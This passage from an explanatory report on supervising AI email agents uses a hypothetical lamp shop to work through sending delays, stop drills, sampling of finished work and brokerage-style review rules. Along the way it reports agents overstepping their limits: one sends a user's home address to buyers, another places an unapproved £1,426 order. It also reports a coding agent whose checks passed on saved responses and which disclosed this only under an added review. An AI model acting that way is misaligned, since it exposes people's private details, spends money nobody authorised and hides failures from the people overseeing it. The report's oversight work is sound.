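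Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Anthropic plausibly interprets this fall as a sign of a better agent and the rise among the public as a sign of active monitoring. But if good supervision can go with either a rise or a fall, the interruption rate alone can't show how well people supervise. An experiment could show more by planting mistakes in running sessions and comparing how often new and experienced users stopped the mistakes.

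Anthropic also found that on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Such questions are useful, but the company cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary ones or stop at the wrong moments. A count of questions also omits the times Claude should have asked but didn't.

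### Developers who rarely watched

Interviews give some idea of what people do between interruptions. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Nearly all the developers used agents several times a week, and 12 worked at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked.

They rarely monitored an agent in real time, and most never made a point of reading its reasoning as it worked. When they did look, they skimmed. They noticed trouble from rough signs, such as a task that took unusually long or a conversation with too many turns. One developer reported that after 30 minutes to an hour the agent "starts doing random things". For an email agent that normally runs all week, a long run is not a sign of trouble.

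The developers put more effort into preparing the task and reviewing the result than into watching the agent. They set limits, agreed on a plan and broke large jobs into small ones, then checked the finished code, often by running tests instead of reading every line. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers watched little because the tasks were small, and an agent that finishes quickly leaves little to watch. This is a reasonable way to work, and it counts somewhat against the idea that experienced users monitor closely when they interrupt. A person who glances at a slow task and stops it would add to Anthropic's interruption count without following the work.

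Seventeen people, most from one company, can't show what users in general do, and they were describing agents from mid-2025. The larger problem for the lamp shop is that reviewing work afterwards suits code better than email. Developers can usually test and reject code before anyone depends on it, but a customer may have read a sent reply by the time the owner reviews it.

### What undoing means in a mailbox

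Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions on its developer interface were irreversible, giving the example of sending an email to a customer. The shop's agent ends its work on 600 of every 1,000 messages by sending such an email. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic counts every tool call, including those that only read something, but a low average across all agents doesn't mean that an agent handling email rarely takes irreversible actions.

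| What the agent did | How the owner undoes it | What she can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Archived a customer's message | Returns it to the inbox | The time the customer waited |
| Moved a message to the trash | Restores it within Gmail's 30 days | Anything missed meanwhile |
| Created a filter | Deletes it and searches for the mail it hid | Any deadline that passed |
| Wrote a reply that is waiting to be sent | Cancels it | Nothing, because nobody received it |
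| Delivered a reply with a mistake | Sends a correction | What the customer did after reading it |
| Forwarded private details | Asks the recipient to delete them | The disclosure |

The last row of the table describes what happened to Matt Robb, who makes videos about technology. Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you* reports that he asked Meta's Muse to help him sell some items online. The agent wrote a message template containing his home address, and he expected it to check with him before sharing the address. But he had chosen "allow always" instead of "allow one time", so Muse sent it to everyone who made an offer. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* recommends telling an agent that approval of one message doesn't cover later ones. That is sensible advice, but it is an instruction to the agent, and Robb's setting had already given permission. He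 could stop further messages, but he couldn't take back the address from the people who had already received it.

A correction works better for a wrong price, provided it arrives before the customer acts on that price. It should state what was wrong, give the right information and explain what the shop will do about the mistake. The owner should write it herself, because an agent that misunderstood the offer may misunderstand the correction too.

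### What an hour's delay can prevent

A sending delay gives the owner time to cancel a reply before anyone receives it. The undo button in many mail programs works this way, but usually for only a few seconds, and it may not cover messages that an agent sends through a connector. The owner could instead switch off the agent's sending tool, have the agent save replies as drafts, and use a small program to send each one an hour later. The program would need a pause button that works without the agent. It should also hold a reply if the customer writes again within the hour, since the answer may be out of date.

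Suppose the owner tells the agent on Monday evening to offer a hotel 20% off its order. The agent misunderstands, and from 11 p.m. it offers 20% off in every reply. A rule that looks for currency signs, dates and the word "refund" doesn't catch this. The 120 replies a week that need approval wait for her, but the other 480 go out unread, which is four an hour if they are spread evenly around the clock from Monday to Friday.

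| Time before someone pauses sending | Faulty replies delivered without a delay | Delivered with a one-hour delay |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 12 | 8 |
| 9 hours, from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. | 36 | 32 |

The delay prevents all the damage if someone notices the fault within the hour. After that, it lets the owner stop at most four replies, however long the fault lasts. The delay helps more with a sudden burst of replies. If the agent returned from an outage and wrote 100 replies in ten minutes, the owner would still have 50 minutes to stop them all.

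Delaying replies does not reduce the number of faulty ones sent if she relies on customers to report mistakes. Suppose the first customer to receive the offer questions it two hours later. Without a delay, the agent has sent eight faulty replies by then. With a one-hour delay, the first reply and the question both come an hour later. By then the agent has written twelve replies, of which eight have gone out and four are waiting. The delay helps only if someone or something inspects the waiting replies before customers see them.

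At night, she could therefore hold everything until she has looked at the queue in the morning. All 36 faulty replies would still be there at 8 a.m., and few customers who write at midnight expect an answer overnight. She wouldn't have to read all 36 to find a fault they share. If she spots a given mistake one time in three, she has an 87% chance of noticing it at least once in five replies, which take 3 minutes 20 seconds to read. The real chance could be lower, because whatever makes her overlook the offer once may make her overlook it again. She would also miss most of the isolated errors, because they will be in the replies she doesn't read.

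### A stop drill for the lamp shop

Suppose the owner has the one-hour delay but no overnight hold, and a customer phones at 8 a.m. on Tuesday to ask about the discount. By then 32 faulty replies have gone out and four are waiting. If the customer had emailed instead, the agent handling the mailbox might have confirmed the discount or archived the question. The agent should escalate any message that disputes something it wrote, and customers need a way to reach a person without going through the agent.

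The shop assistant takes the call, so she has to be able to act without finding the owner. She should pause sending first, because the queue will keep sending after the agent has stopped.

| Step | Who does it, and where | What may still be running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause the sending queue | Owner or assistant, from a phone | The agent, which can still archive mail |
| Stop the agent and pause its scheduled tasks | Owner, in the agent's app | The agent's permission to use the mailbox |
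| Remove that permission | Owner, in her Google account from any browser | A browser in which the agent is logged in to Gmail |
| Sign that browser out | Owner, in her Google account | Filters the agent created |
| Delete those filters | Owner, in Gmail | Nothing the agent set up in the mailbox |

Logging out of the AI company's app doesn't replace the middle steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* state that the page for ending active sessions doesn't manage connected apps. Logging out everywhere can also take up to 30 minutes to reach other devices, according to *Who's Logged Into Your ChatGPT?*. The shop's agent could write two more replies in that time.

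The right device for stopping an agent depends on where the agent runs. In ChatGPT's Work mode, cloud conversations sync to the user's phone, while local ones stay on the computer, according to a later entry in the same release notes. An owner who leaves a local agent running in the shop overnight may have to go back to stop it. In a larger company, an administrator may be able to act for her. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise Edu release notes* describe a page where administrators can review connected users and disable an outside app's access. The lamp shop has no administrator, so the assistant needs at least the pause button, and preferably written steps for reaching the owner.

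Once sending has stopped, the owner reads the four waiting replies, removes the offer and releases whatever is still correct. She does the same with the nine or so replies held overnight for her approval, since the fault affected those too. Then she finds the 32 customers who received the offer by checking Gmail's sent folder, because the agent's own account of the night might leave some out.

She also has to decide whether to honour the discount. It costs the shop $10.40 on a $52 lamp, so if eight of the 32 customers each buy one, she loses $83.20. Writing 32 corrections at 4 minutes each would take 2 hours 8 minutes, worth $64 at $30 an hour. Some customers would also resent losing the offer. Honouring it is probably the better choice for single lamps. For another order of 200, she would phone the buyer that morning.

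Before she restarts the agent, she needs to find out why it made the offer. If it saved "customers get 20% off" to its memory, it will start offering the discount again as soon as she reconnects the mailbox. She should delete that entry, correct the instruction and hold all replies for review during the first day.

The assistant should practise all this on a quiet afternoon, with messages addressed to herself, and time it. If she needs 40 minutes to find the pause button, a one-hour delay leaves her only 20 minutes to notice the fault.

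## Checking a sample of finished work

The stop drill starts only when someone notices a fault. In an ordinary week, the lamp shop's agent makes six material errors in its 600 replies and archives seven messages that needed an answer, and the owner may never hear of any of them. She can estimate how common such errors are by reviewing a sample of the agent's finished work. The results also help her decide which messages the agent may send without asking, and when it should start asking again.

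### Drawing the samples

The owner should write down what counts as a material error before she opens the first message, because people tend to adjust their standard to the work in front of them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who asked an agent for every tuna appetiser on a recipe website, noticed that it had returned five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". That is reasonable for recipes, but an owner who counts a wrong delivery date as an error one week but not the next can't compare the two weeks' results.

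For the shop, material errors could include a wrong price, date or policy, a promise nobody authorised, private details sent to the wrong person, and a question left unanswered. Clumsy wording wouldn't count as a material error. If she is unsure about a mistake, she can ask herself whether she would write to the customer to correct it.

She then draws a separate random sample from each group of messages, because each group can go wrong in a different way.

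| Group | Messages a week | Random sample | What she asks about each one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent replies | 600 | 60 | Is the reply true and authorised, and does it answer the customer? |
| Archived messages | 350 | 50 | Did this message need an answer? |
| Escalated messages | 50 | 10 | Did the agent need to ask, and did its summary leave anything out? |

A single sample of 60 from the whole mailbox would be simpler, but on average it would contain 36 sent replies, 21 archived messages and only three escalated ones, too few to judge how well the agent escalates.

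As in the stop drill, the owner should work from Gmail's sent folder, not the agent's action log. She can use a spreadsheet to pick the messages at random. If she just reads the latest 60, her sample will mostly cover Friday afternoon.

The reviewer already reads all 50 escalated messages, so checking a sample of them takes little extra time. For ten of them, she reads the customer's message before the agent's summary and compares the two. Messages that the agent answered but should have escalated will be among the sent replies.

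Random samples will contain few of the messages that could do the most damage, so she adds extra checks for those. She might read every refund, every complaint that mentions an electric shock, and the first twenty replies after a price change. She should record these results separately, because risky messages probably contain more errors than the rest, and adding them to the random sample would overstate the agent's error rate.

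### Why the log isn't enough

For each sampled reply, the owner reads the customer's message and then the reply, and checks the reply's facts against the price list and the order. She opens the agent's log last, mainly to find out how an error arose. Zhu and Cai likewise recommend that people checking any agent's work compare what happened with what the user asked for, instead of asking the model whether it succeeded.

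Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find an agent's errors from the record of its work. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company who knew something about agents. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and displays its plan, a description of each action and a series of screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, and 16 of the 31 attempts they completed ended in a wrong result. One participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes and believed the log, which showed three items going into the basket, but the basket held only two. Another task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of the 12 attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer.

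The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished task. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was used with different tasks, so the differences may partly reflect easier tasks. The checklist also took longest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer.

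Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. Reviewers can easily make the same mistake with an email log, because the steps look just as reasonable whether the agent quoted $45 or $52.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant screenshot and log entry. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the old interface and four with the new one, and half the answers were wrong. They judged 73% correctly with the old interface and 77% with the new one, but in such a small study the difference could easily be chance. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain came from people no longer rejecting right answers.

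With the new interface, people who recognised a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average, down from 271. But confidence among people who accepted a wrong answer also rose, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that a column of green ticks contributed to the rise in confidence. Participants could also redo the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden some of the difference between the interfaces.

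The agent's assumptions are still worth recording, because participants used them to find errors. If the agent logs its assumption that the customer wanted the same colour of lamp, the owner knows to check the colour. A green tick beside "price checked" is less useful when the agent adds it.

### Monitors that pick out decisions

Another program could search the log and point the owner to the decisions that need her attention. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in this role on three sets of 100 software examples.

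The first set used specifications with requirements deleted, and the monitor had to find the choices in the program that the specification no longer determined. In the second, each program was changed in five ways that contradicted its documentation but still passed its tests. The third came from real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor had to identify the decision that led to the objection.

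Each model worked once from the raw material and once from a version in which an ordinary program had grouped related requests, actions and results and linked each to its source. The organised version helped most models on most measures. In the real sessions, it led all eight to point to at least one correct piece of evidence more often, but their success rates were still only 37% to 61%.

Working from the raw material, three of the models averaged 67% on the shortest sessions but only 42% on the longest. The organised version added about 11 percentage points on the longest sessions. Finding the right evidence didn't guarantee understanding it, since one model found it more often with the organised version but described the decision slightly less accurately.

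Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks. In one task, the checks on a connection to an outside service had passed because the program reused saved responses instead of contacting the service. Codex disclosed this only when the added review was running. The five tasks were chosen cases, so they illustrate the method but can't show how often it works.

This study didn't measure whether people review better with a monitor's help, and software projects differ from a shop's mail. A monitor could still suggest messages for the owner to check in addition to her random sample, but it shouldn't replace that sample, which is how she would discover the kinds of error the monitor misses.

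### What sixty replies can reveal

If the agent sends all 600 replies without approval, reading a random 60 of them takes the owner 40 minutes, at 40 seconds each. Each of the six errors has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample. The probability that none of them is in it is about 0.9^6, or 53%, so the sample contains at least one error in about 47% of weeks.

She also has to notice the error when it is in her sample. If she notices one error in three, each error has only a one-in-thirty chance of being both sampled and noticed. She will then find an error in about 18% of weeks, and wait five or six weeks on average for the first one. Going four weeks without finding an error is therefore weak evidence that the agent is accurate.

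With the full two-minute check, the sample takes two hours. If she catches four errors in five, she finds at least one in about 39% of weeks. Skimming 180 replies in the same two hours would raise that to 47% on these figures, but this assumes that every error is equally likely to be noticed. A wrong price looks right to a skimming reader every time, so skimming three times as many replies may not reveal it. For estimating an error rate, the smaller sample with full checks is safer.

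The estimate will still be rough. If she finds one error in 60 replies, her estimate of the error rate is 1.7%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 0.1% to nearly 9%. A sample of this size is better at revealing a common fault. If a misread instruction spoiled 30 of the week's 600 replies, the sample would contain at least one of them about 96% of the time. Even a reviewer who notices only one in three of the spoiled replies she reads would catch at least one about 64% of the time.

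### Three hundred clean replies

A clean sample can't show that the agent makes no errors, but it can put a limit on how many it makes. Let p be the share of replies that contain a material error. The chance that one random reply is clean is 1 − p, and the chance that n replies are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which a clean sample would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

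Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After checking 300 replies and finding no errors, the owner can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, she would find no errors in 300 replies only about 5% of the time.

The 1% limit holds only if the owner catches every error. If she spots only one in three, her clean sample shows that the rate of errors she would spot is below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 3%. She would have to check 900 replies without finding an error to show that the true rate is below 1%. The table gives the limits, also with 95% confidence, for samples in which she finds a few errors.

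| Errors found in 300 replies | Limit if she misses nothing | Limit if she spots one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 7.8% |

At the agent's actual error rate of 1%, a perfect reviewer would find three errors in 300 replies on average, while a reviewer who catches a third of errors would find none 37% of the time. People also miss more errors when errors are rare, so the owner should estimate her detection rate with planted errors before relying on the left-hand limits.

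At 60 replies a week, she needs five weeks to reach 300. If the AI company replaces the model in the third week, the replies from the first two weeks will have come from an agent she no longer uses. The 300 replies also need to be varied. If 200 of them are about delivery times, she has learned little about how the agent handles returns.

The mix of messages in the sample matters even more when the owner wants to let the agent send one kind of message without approval. About a fifth of the replies state a price, promise a date or offer a refund, so a random sample of 300 would include only about 60 of them. If all 60 were clean, the rule of three would put their error rate below 5%, which is not a low enough limit to justify ending approval.

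### Widening and narrowing the agent's authority

The owner already checks each of these 120 replies before it goes out, so she doesn't need a separate sample. She only has to record how many replies of each kind she checked and how many of those contained a material error.

The number of clean checks she needs depends on how much a mistake costs. At $30 an hour, a two-minute check costs $1 of her time. If a certain kind of mistake costs the shop C dollars and she catches a share s of such mistakes, each check saves the shop p × s × C on average. Approval is worth keeping while that saving is more than $1. After n clean checks, the rule of three puts p × s below 3/n, so each check saves less than 3C/n. This limit falls to $1 when n reaches 3C.

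The result does not depend on the reviewer's detection rate, because a careless reviewer learns less from a clean record but also loses less by stopping her reviews.

If a wrong delivery date costs the shop $50 on average, the owner needs to check 150 delivery dates and find no errors before she lets the agent send them on its own. For a mistake that costs $1,400, such as the wrong price on the hotel's order for 200 lamps, she needs 4,200 checks without an error. At four such orders a week, that would take about 20 years, so large orders should still require approval.

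The 120 replies as a group won't qualify either. One in 24 contains an error, so she would almost certainly find one long before the 150th check. A narrower category might qualify, such as delivery dates that a program copies directly from the courier's schedule.

The formula counts only money. Zhu and Cai propose giving an agent more authority only where there is evidence that people can limit it, detect its failures and recover from them, in addition to evidence that it is accurate. By that standard, an agent would never be allowed to delete anything permanently, however many checks it passed, because the owner couldn't recover from a mistake.

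Once a kind of reply qualifies, she can relax her review in stages. She might let the agent send these replies without approval and read a random half of them the same evening. After a month she might read a quarter, and eventually check them only as part of the ordinary weekly sample. The early stages take nearly as much time as approval did, but they show whether the agent still performs well when nobody reads its replies before they go out.

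She should also decide in advance when to bring back approval. One minor error in the weekly 60 isn't enough reason to do so. Even if nothing has changed and she misses nothing, she will find two or more errors in about 11% of weeks and three or more in fewer than 2%, so three in one week would be a sensible trigger. After a single error, she can read another twenty replies of the same kind to see whether it is part of a pattern.

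An agent that makes a serious error should immediately need approval for its actions again, even if the error rate in its sampled work is low. In March 2026, Semafor reported on seven agents organising a technology networking event under the supervision of three people. One agent placed a catering order for £1,426 without approval and lost its access to email.

The agent should need approval again for a while after it gets a new model, a new tool or a rewritten instruction. It should also need approval if the owner stops checking samples of its work, even for a few weeks, because those checks were her reason for removing the approval step.

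### The archive needs its own sample

A reviewer who samples the sent replies will miss the seven archived messages that needed an answer, and customers are less likely to report being ignored than to question a wrong price.

A random sample of 50 of the 350 archived messages has about a two-thirds chance of including at least one of the seven errors, and reading it takes under 17 minutes at 20 seconds a message. She can do better if she knows where the errors are likely to be. Suppose that 250 of the messages come from senders she has listed as automatic, and that six of the seven errors are among the other 100.

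If she reads all of the 100 and a random 50 of the 250, she spends 50 minutes and can expect to see about six of the errors. If she spent the same time on a random 150 of the 350, she could expect to see only three.

She still needs to check the 50 messages from automatic senders, because a courier's failed-delivery notice looks much like its advertising. If she finds no errors in those 50, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the error rate for this group, or as many as 15 missed messages a week. After six weeks without an error, the limit would fall to 1%.

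With six errors in 100, the agent isn't ready to be given permission to archive mail from anyone outside the owner's list of automatic senders.

The owner should also check the archive more often than the sent folder, because she can still answer a forgotten message. Reading 20 of the 100 each working day takes her under seven minutes, and a customer who wrote on Monday doesn't have to wait until the weekend review.

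### Errors between messages

Gaskell, another agent in Semafor's report, emailed a reporter to offer an "exclusive" about the networking event. The reporter found that Gaskell had offered the same exclusive to others. Someone who read only one of those emails would have seen an ordinary, if clumsy, invitation, because the error was visible only when comparing emails.

The lamp shop's agent could easily do the same. It could promise the last brass lamp to two customers, or quote the same hotel one price on Tuesday and another on Thursday. It could also promise Friday delivery to 40 people when the courier's van holds 25 parcels. Each reply might match the price list and the stock count when the agent wrote it.

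Reading a random sample of messages is a poor way to find such errors. If two of the week's 600 replies contradict each other, a sample of 60 has only about a 1% chance of including both. Even then, the owner would have to remember the first reply when she reached the second, perhaps 30 replies later.

She can sample customers instead. Each week she picks ten at random and reads everything the agent sent them, in order, including replies from earlier weeks. She would then see the hotel's two prices and a customer who had asked the same question three times.

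It wouldn't reveal the problem with the brass lamp, because that promise went to two different people. To catch that, the shop needs a running list of its promises, with the item, customer and date for each. A simple program can then compare the promised lamps with the stock and the promised deliveries with the space in the van. The agent can add entries as it writes, but the owner should check the list against the replies she samples, because the agent will leave out any promise it doesn't recognise as one.

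### How brokerage firms review email

American brokerage firms have faced a similar problem with human staff for decades. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, sets rules for how firms supervise their brokers. Regulators once required firms to review all of their brokers' correspondence about securities transactions. They relaxed this requirement in 1998 because the growth of email had made it hard to meet, according to draft guidance from 2007 on FINRA's website.

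FINRA's current rule, *3110. Supervision*, requires firms to review correspondence to identify complaints, customers' instructions, money and securities, and subjects specified in other rules. Beyond that, each firm decides how much to review based on risk. If a firm lets brokers send messages without review, it must train them in its procedures, document the training, and follow up to make sure they comply.

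The rule also requires the firm's record to identify the reviewer, the message, the date and any action the firm took on a significant problem. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review." A supervisor may delegate parts of the review but remains responsible for it. Firms must normally bar supervisors from supervising their own activities.

Most of this would suit the lamp shop. The owner could check every complaint, sample the rest, and keep a dated list of what she read and changed. The ban on supervising oneself is a good reason not to let the agent grade its own replies.

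FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 07-59*, from December 2007, allows firms to review messages automatically, manually or both ways, and mentions programs that search for keywords or draw random samples. According to a summary of the proposed version by the law firm WilmerHale (2007), firms could read a reasonable percentage of messages at random, and look more closely at an employee's mail after a complaint or an audit finding.

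Random samples were partly a way to catch what keyword searches missed. InvestmentNews' *SROs issue electronic-communications guidance* reported that the searches could miss encrypted or password-protected documents, so firms might need random reviews as well. The shop's rule about currency signs and the word "refund" similarly misses the phrase "we'll put it right".

A case against the brokerage firm Raymond James shows how a review can fail. Behavox's *FINRA Fine for Raymond James a Timely Reminder* reports that brokers chose which of their own emails their managers would review, and that the firm changed its keyword list only to reduce false alarms, not to find new kinds of risk. Behavox sells surveillance software, so it has an interest in making such failures look serious. Even so, nobody could estimate an error rate from a sample the brokers had picked themselves.

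FINRA has not written separate rules for AI agents. *GenAI*, part of its 2026 oversight report, says the existing rules apply whatever technology firms use. It suggests that firms consider where a person should oversee an agent, how to track its actions and decisions, and how to restrict it. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs, checking regularly for errors, and recording which version of a model was in use. Recording the version lets a reviewer tell which error-free replies came from the current model.

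These are suggestions, and it is unclear how well a system for supervising brokers will work for software. Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, warned in January 2026 that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes (Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*). State regulators have since urged FINRA to watch firms' use of AI with the public more closely as FINRA considers giving firms more leeway in contacting customers (Corso, 2026, in *FINRA Pressed To Tighten 'Finfluencer,' AI Communications*).

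In its final guidance of October 2026, the Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, asks financial firms to define risk-based conditions under which an agent must get a person's approval, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). The board also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees" and warned that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

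That difference affects how to sample. A brokerage firm with 100 brokers has to sample each broker's work because some may be less careful than others. A single agent writes all of the lamp shop's replies, so one misunderstanding can affect hundreds of them in a day, but this also makes a small sample much more likely to include an example of it.

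## What people still see of the work

By reviewing samples of finished work, the lamp shop's owner can still learn some of what she used to learn by answering her own mail. But she checks the samples for errors, and when a reply is correct, she may miss something else she would have wanted to know.

### From a thousand messages to fifty

Before she delegated anything, the owner saw all 1,000 messages a week and answered about 650 of them. If she now lets the agent send every routine reply without approval, she reads the 50 messages it escalates and a short summary each working day. The summary is much like the morning briefing that, according to The Indian Express, Claude Duet compiles from its user's inbox and calendar.

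She used to read about 52,000 words a week from those 650 customers, at about 80 words a message. She now reads 50 escalated messages, about 4,000 words in total, and five 150-word summaries, which together come to about 9% as much. If she still approves the 120 replies involving prices, dates or refunds, and each prompt shows the customer's question, she hears directly from 170 customers, about a quarter of the total.

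She now knows less about what customers say, the messages that reach her are unrepresentative, and she gets less practice answering ordinary ones. A weekly tally of message subjects would add to her knowledge and correct some of the distortion, but it wouldn't give her any practice.

### Correct replies that hide a pattern

Suppose 15 customers a week ask whether a lamp comes with a dimmer. It doesn't, so the agent tells them that and archives the thread. Nobody complains, so the agent has no reason to escalate. As with the cracked lamps, the owner misses the pattern, and she may never think of stocking dimmers.

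Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a similar problem in industrial plants. An automatic controller can "camouflage" a developing failure by correcting each small change, so operators see no trend until the process is beyond control. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor what they control for unusual movements. The shop could use a program that counts messages by subject each week and reports any count well above normal.

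The owner also loses track of what the shop has told people. If the hotel's buyer phones about a delivery date, she may not know about it, because the agent made the promise. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) gives some idea of how quickly this happens. Of 26 students who wrote code without AI, 85% could accurately recall a line of it straight afterwards, compared with 48% of the 29 who had AI assistance. At a later test, 41% of the assisted students couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. The assisted students also finished sooner, in 16 minutes on average instead of 24, so part of the difference may come from spending less time with the code.

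In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), professional programmers reported that when they worked with AI, they lost track of what their code was supposed to do more often and talked through problems with colleagues less. They reported practically no change in how often they found and fixed bugs. All of these answers are the programmers' own impressions of their work.

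Forgetting matters less for email than for code in one respect, because the owner can search for the hotel's thread while the buyer is on the phone. But search only helps when she knows what to look for. Nobody will phone to ask why she doesn't sell dimmers, so no call will prompt her to search for emails about them.

### A mailbox made of exceptions

Escalated messages are unusual by design, so they could give the owner a distorted view of the 650 messages that need an answer. The invented figures below show how large the distortion could be.

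| Kind of message | Sent by customers | Escalated to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery questions | 300 | 5 |
| Questions about products and prices | 200 | 5 |
| Thanks, confirmations and other short notes | 90 | 0 |
| Complaints | 60 | 40 |

Complaints are 9% of what customers send but 80% of what she reads. After a few months, she might change supplier or tighten her returns policy because she wrongly thinks many customers are unhappy. If the agent instead settled every complaint itself and escalated only large orders, the shop would look healthier than it was.

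A daily summary doesn't reliably correct this, because the agent also decides what goes into it. An agent that treats the dimmer question as settled will probably leave it out. A clear summary may also be easy to forget. Bainbridge cited research showing that people remember information better the more they have to think about its meaning, and she wondered how much operators would learn from a display so good that they took it in without thinking. She was speculating, but it's a reason for the owner to want some of her customers' own words in the summary.

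The technology writer M.G. Siegler lets three agents, Muse, Dots and Duet, sort his email and choose what he sees. In *Blame My AI Agent* (2026), he explains that he used to clear his inbox every day by "snoozing" messages, which hides them until later, and that he probably spent more time managing email than answering it. Now each agent gives him a summary every morning, and a page he built in Muse lists the messages he needs to answer, with any deadlines. At first he kept checking the inbox himself, but a few months later he is comfortable giving up control.

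He still writes every reply himself. He turns down the agents' drafts because he wants to know what they are saying in his name and finds reviewing drafts tedious. This is sensible, given how badly people review drafts, and it keeps him in practice as a writer. But he lets the agents decide which messages deserve an answer. He reports that they are very good at this, but someone who has stopped opening his inbox will often learn of a missed message only if the sender tries again. His title is a joke about this, offering the agent as an excuse for mail he never answered.

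Siegler is testing three agents on the same inbox, so he can notice when one flags a message that another left out. Most people lack this protection. Muse, the first of the three to launch, had been available for only 11 weeks when he wrote, which is too little time to find out whether he will lose touch with the people who write to him.

### The person kept for emergencies

*Ironies of Automation* is mainly about practice. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to monitor the system and take over when it failed. Her central irony is that taking over requires skill, but automation removes the daily work that keeps operators skilled.

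Operators lose some physical skills, such as the timing of adjustments. They also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and she argued that such knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Finally, they lose their running sense of what the process is doing. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, whereas someone called to an emergency has to start without that feel. The emergency will also usually be harder than normal operation, so the person who takes over needs more skill than average but may have less.

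The shop's agent writes about 120 routine replies in a five-day week. If it failed on a Tuesday, the owner would have to write that day's share herself. A full week's replies would take her eight hours at 4 minutes each, assuming she still knows the prices and the courier's delivery days. If she had to spend another 50 seconds per reply looking up those facts, the week's total would rise by 1 hour 40 minutes.

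That would be a bad day, but most of the messages could wait until Wednesday. Bainbridge was concerned with failures that people must handle within seconds or minutes, and she observed that people who aren't under time pressure can be impressive problem solvers. The owner also answers 50 difficult messages every week, so she gets more practice than a plant operator who rarely touches the controls. She would be worse off if the agent improved and escalated only five messages a week, because she would have little recent experience to draw on when an unusual one arrived. Bainbridge suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training for this reason.

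Experiments support the part of the argument about awareness. In one published in 1995, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that makes or recommends decisions in a specialised field. After the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with poor awareness of the situation. The amount of awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept. The researchers called this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and one explanation they gave was that people who watch a system take in information more passively than people who run it.

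The obvious response is to share a task instead of handing all of it over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined such intermediate arrangements as a way to keep operators involved. The lamp shop's owner, for example, might read some of the complaints and then set the week's returns policy, while the agent writes the replies. The experiments used simulated control tasks, so they are better evidence that people lose track of a situation than that a shopkeeper forgets how to answer customers over a year.

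### Colonoscopies with the AI off

Evidence about the skills of experienced people comes mainly from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to mark suspected growths on the doctor's screen. The centres used the AI on some days and not others. The study compared only the examinations done without it, in the three months before the AI was introduced and the three months after.

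The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). After they started using it, they found at least one in 145 of 648 examinations done without it (22.4%). The true drop is plausibly between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

This was an observational study, so something other than the AI may have caused the drop. Colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, suggested that the extra workload might explain the result, in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025). The two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

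Another figure from the study makes an outside cause more plausible. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on, which is still below their unaided rate a few months earlier. Fading skill could have lowered both later figures, but so could tired doctors or different patients. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change.

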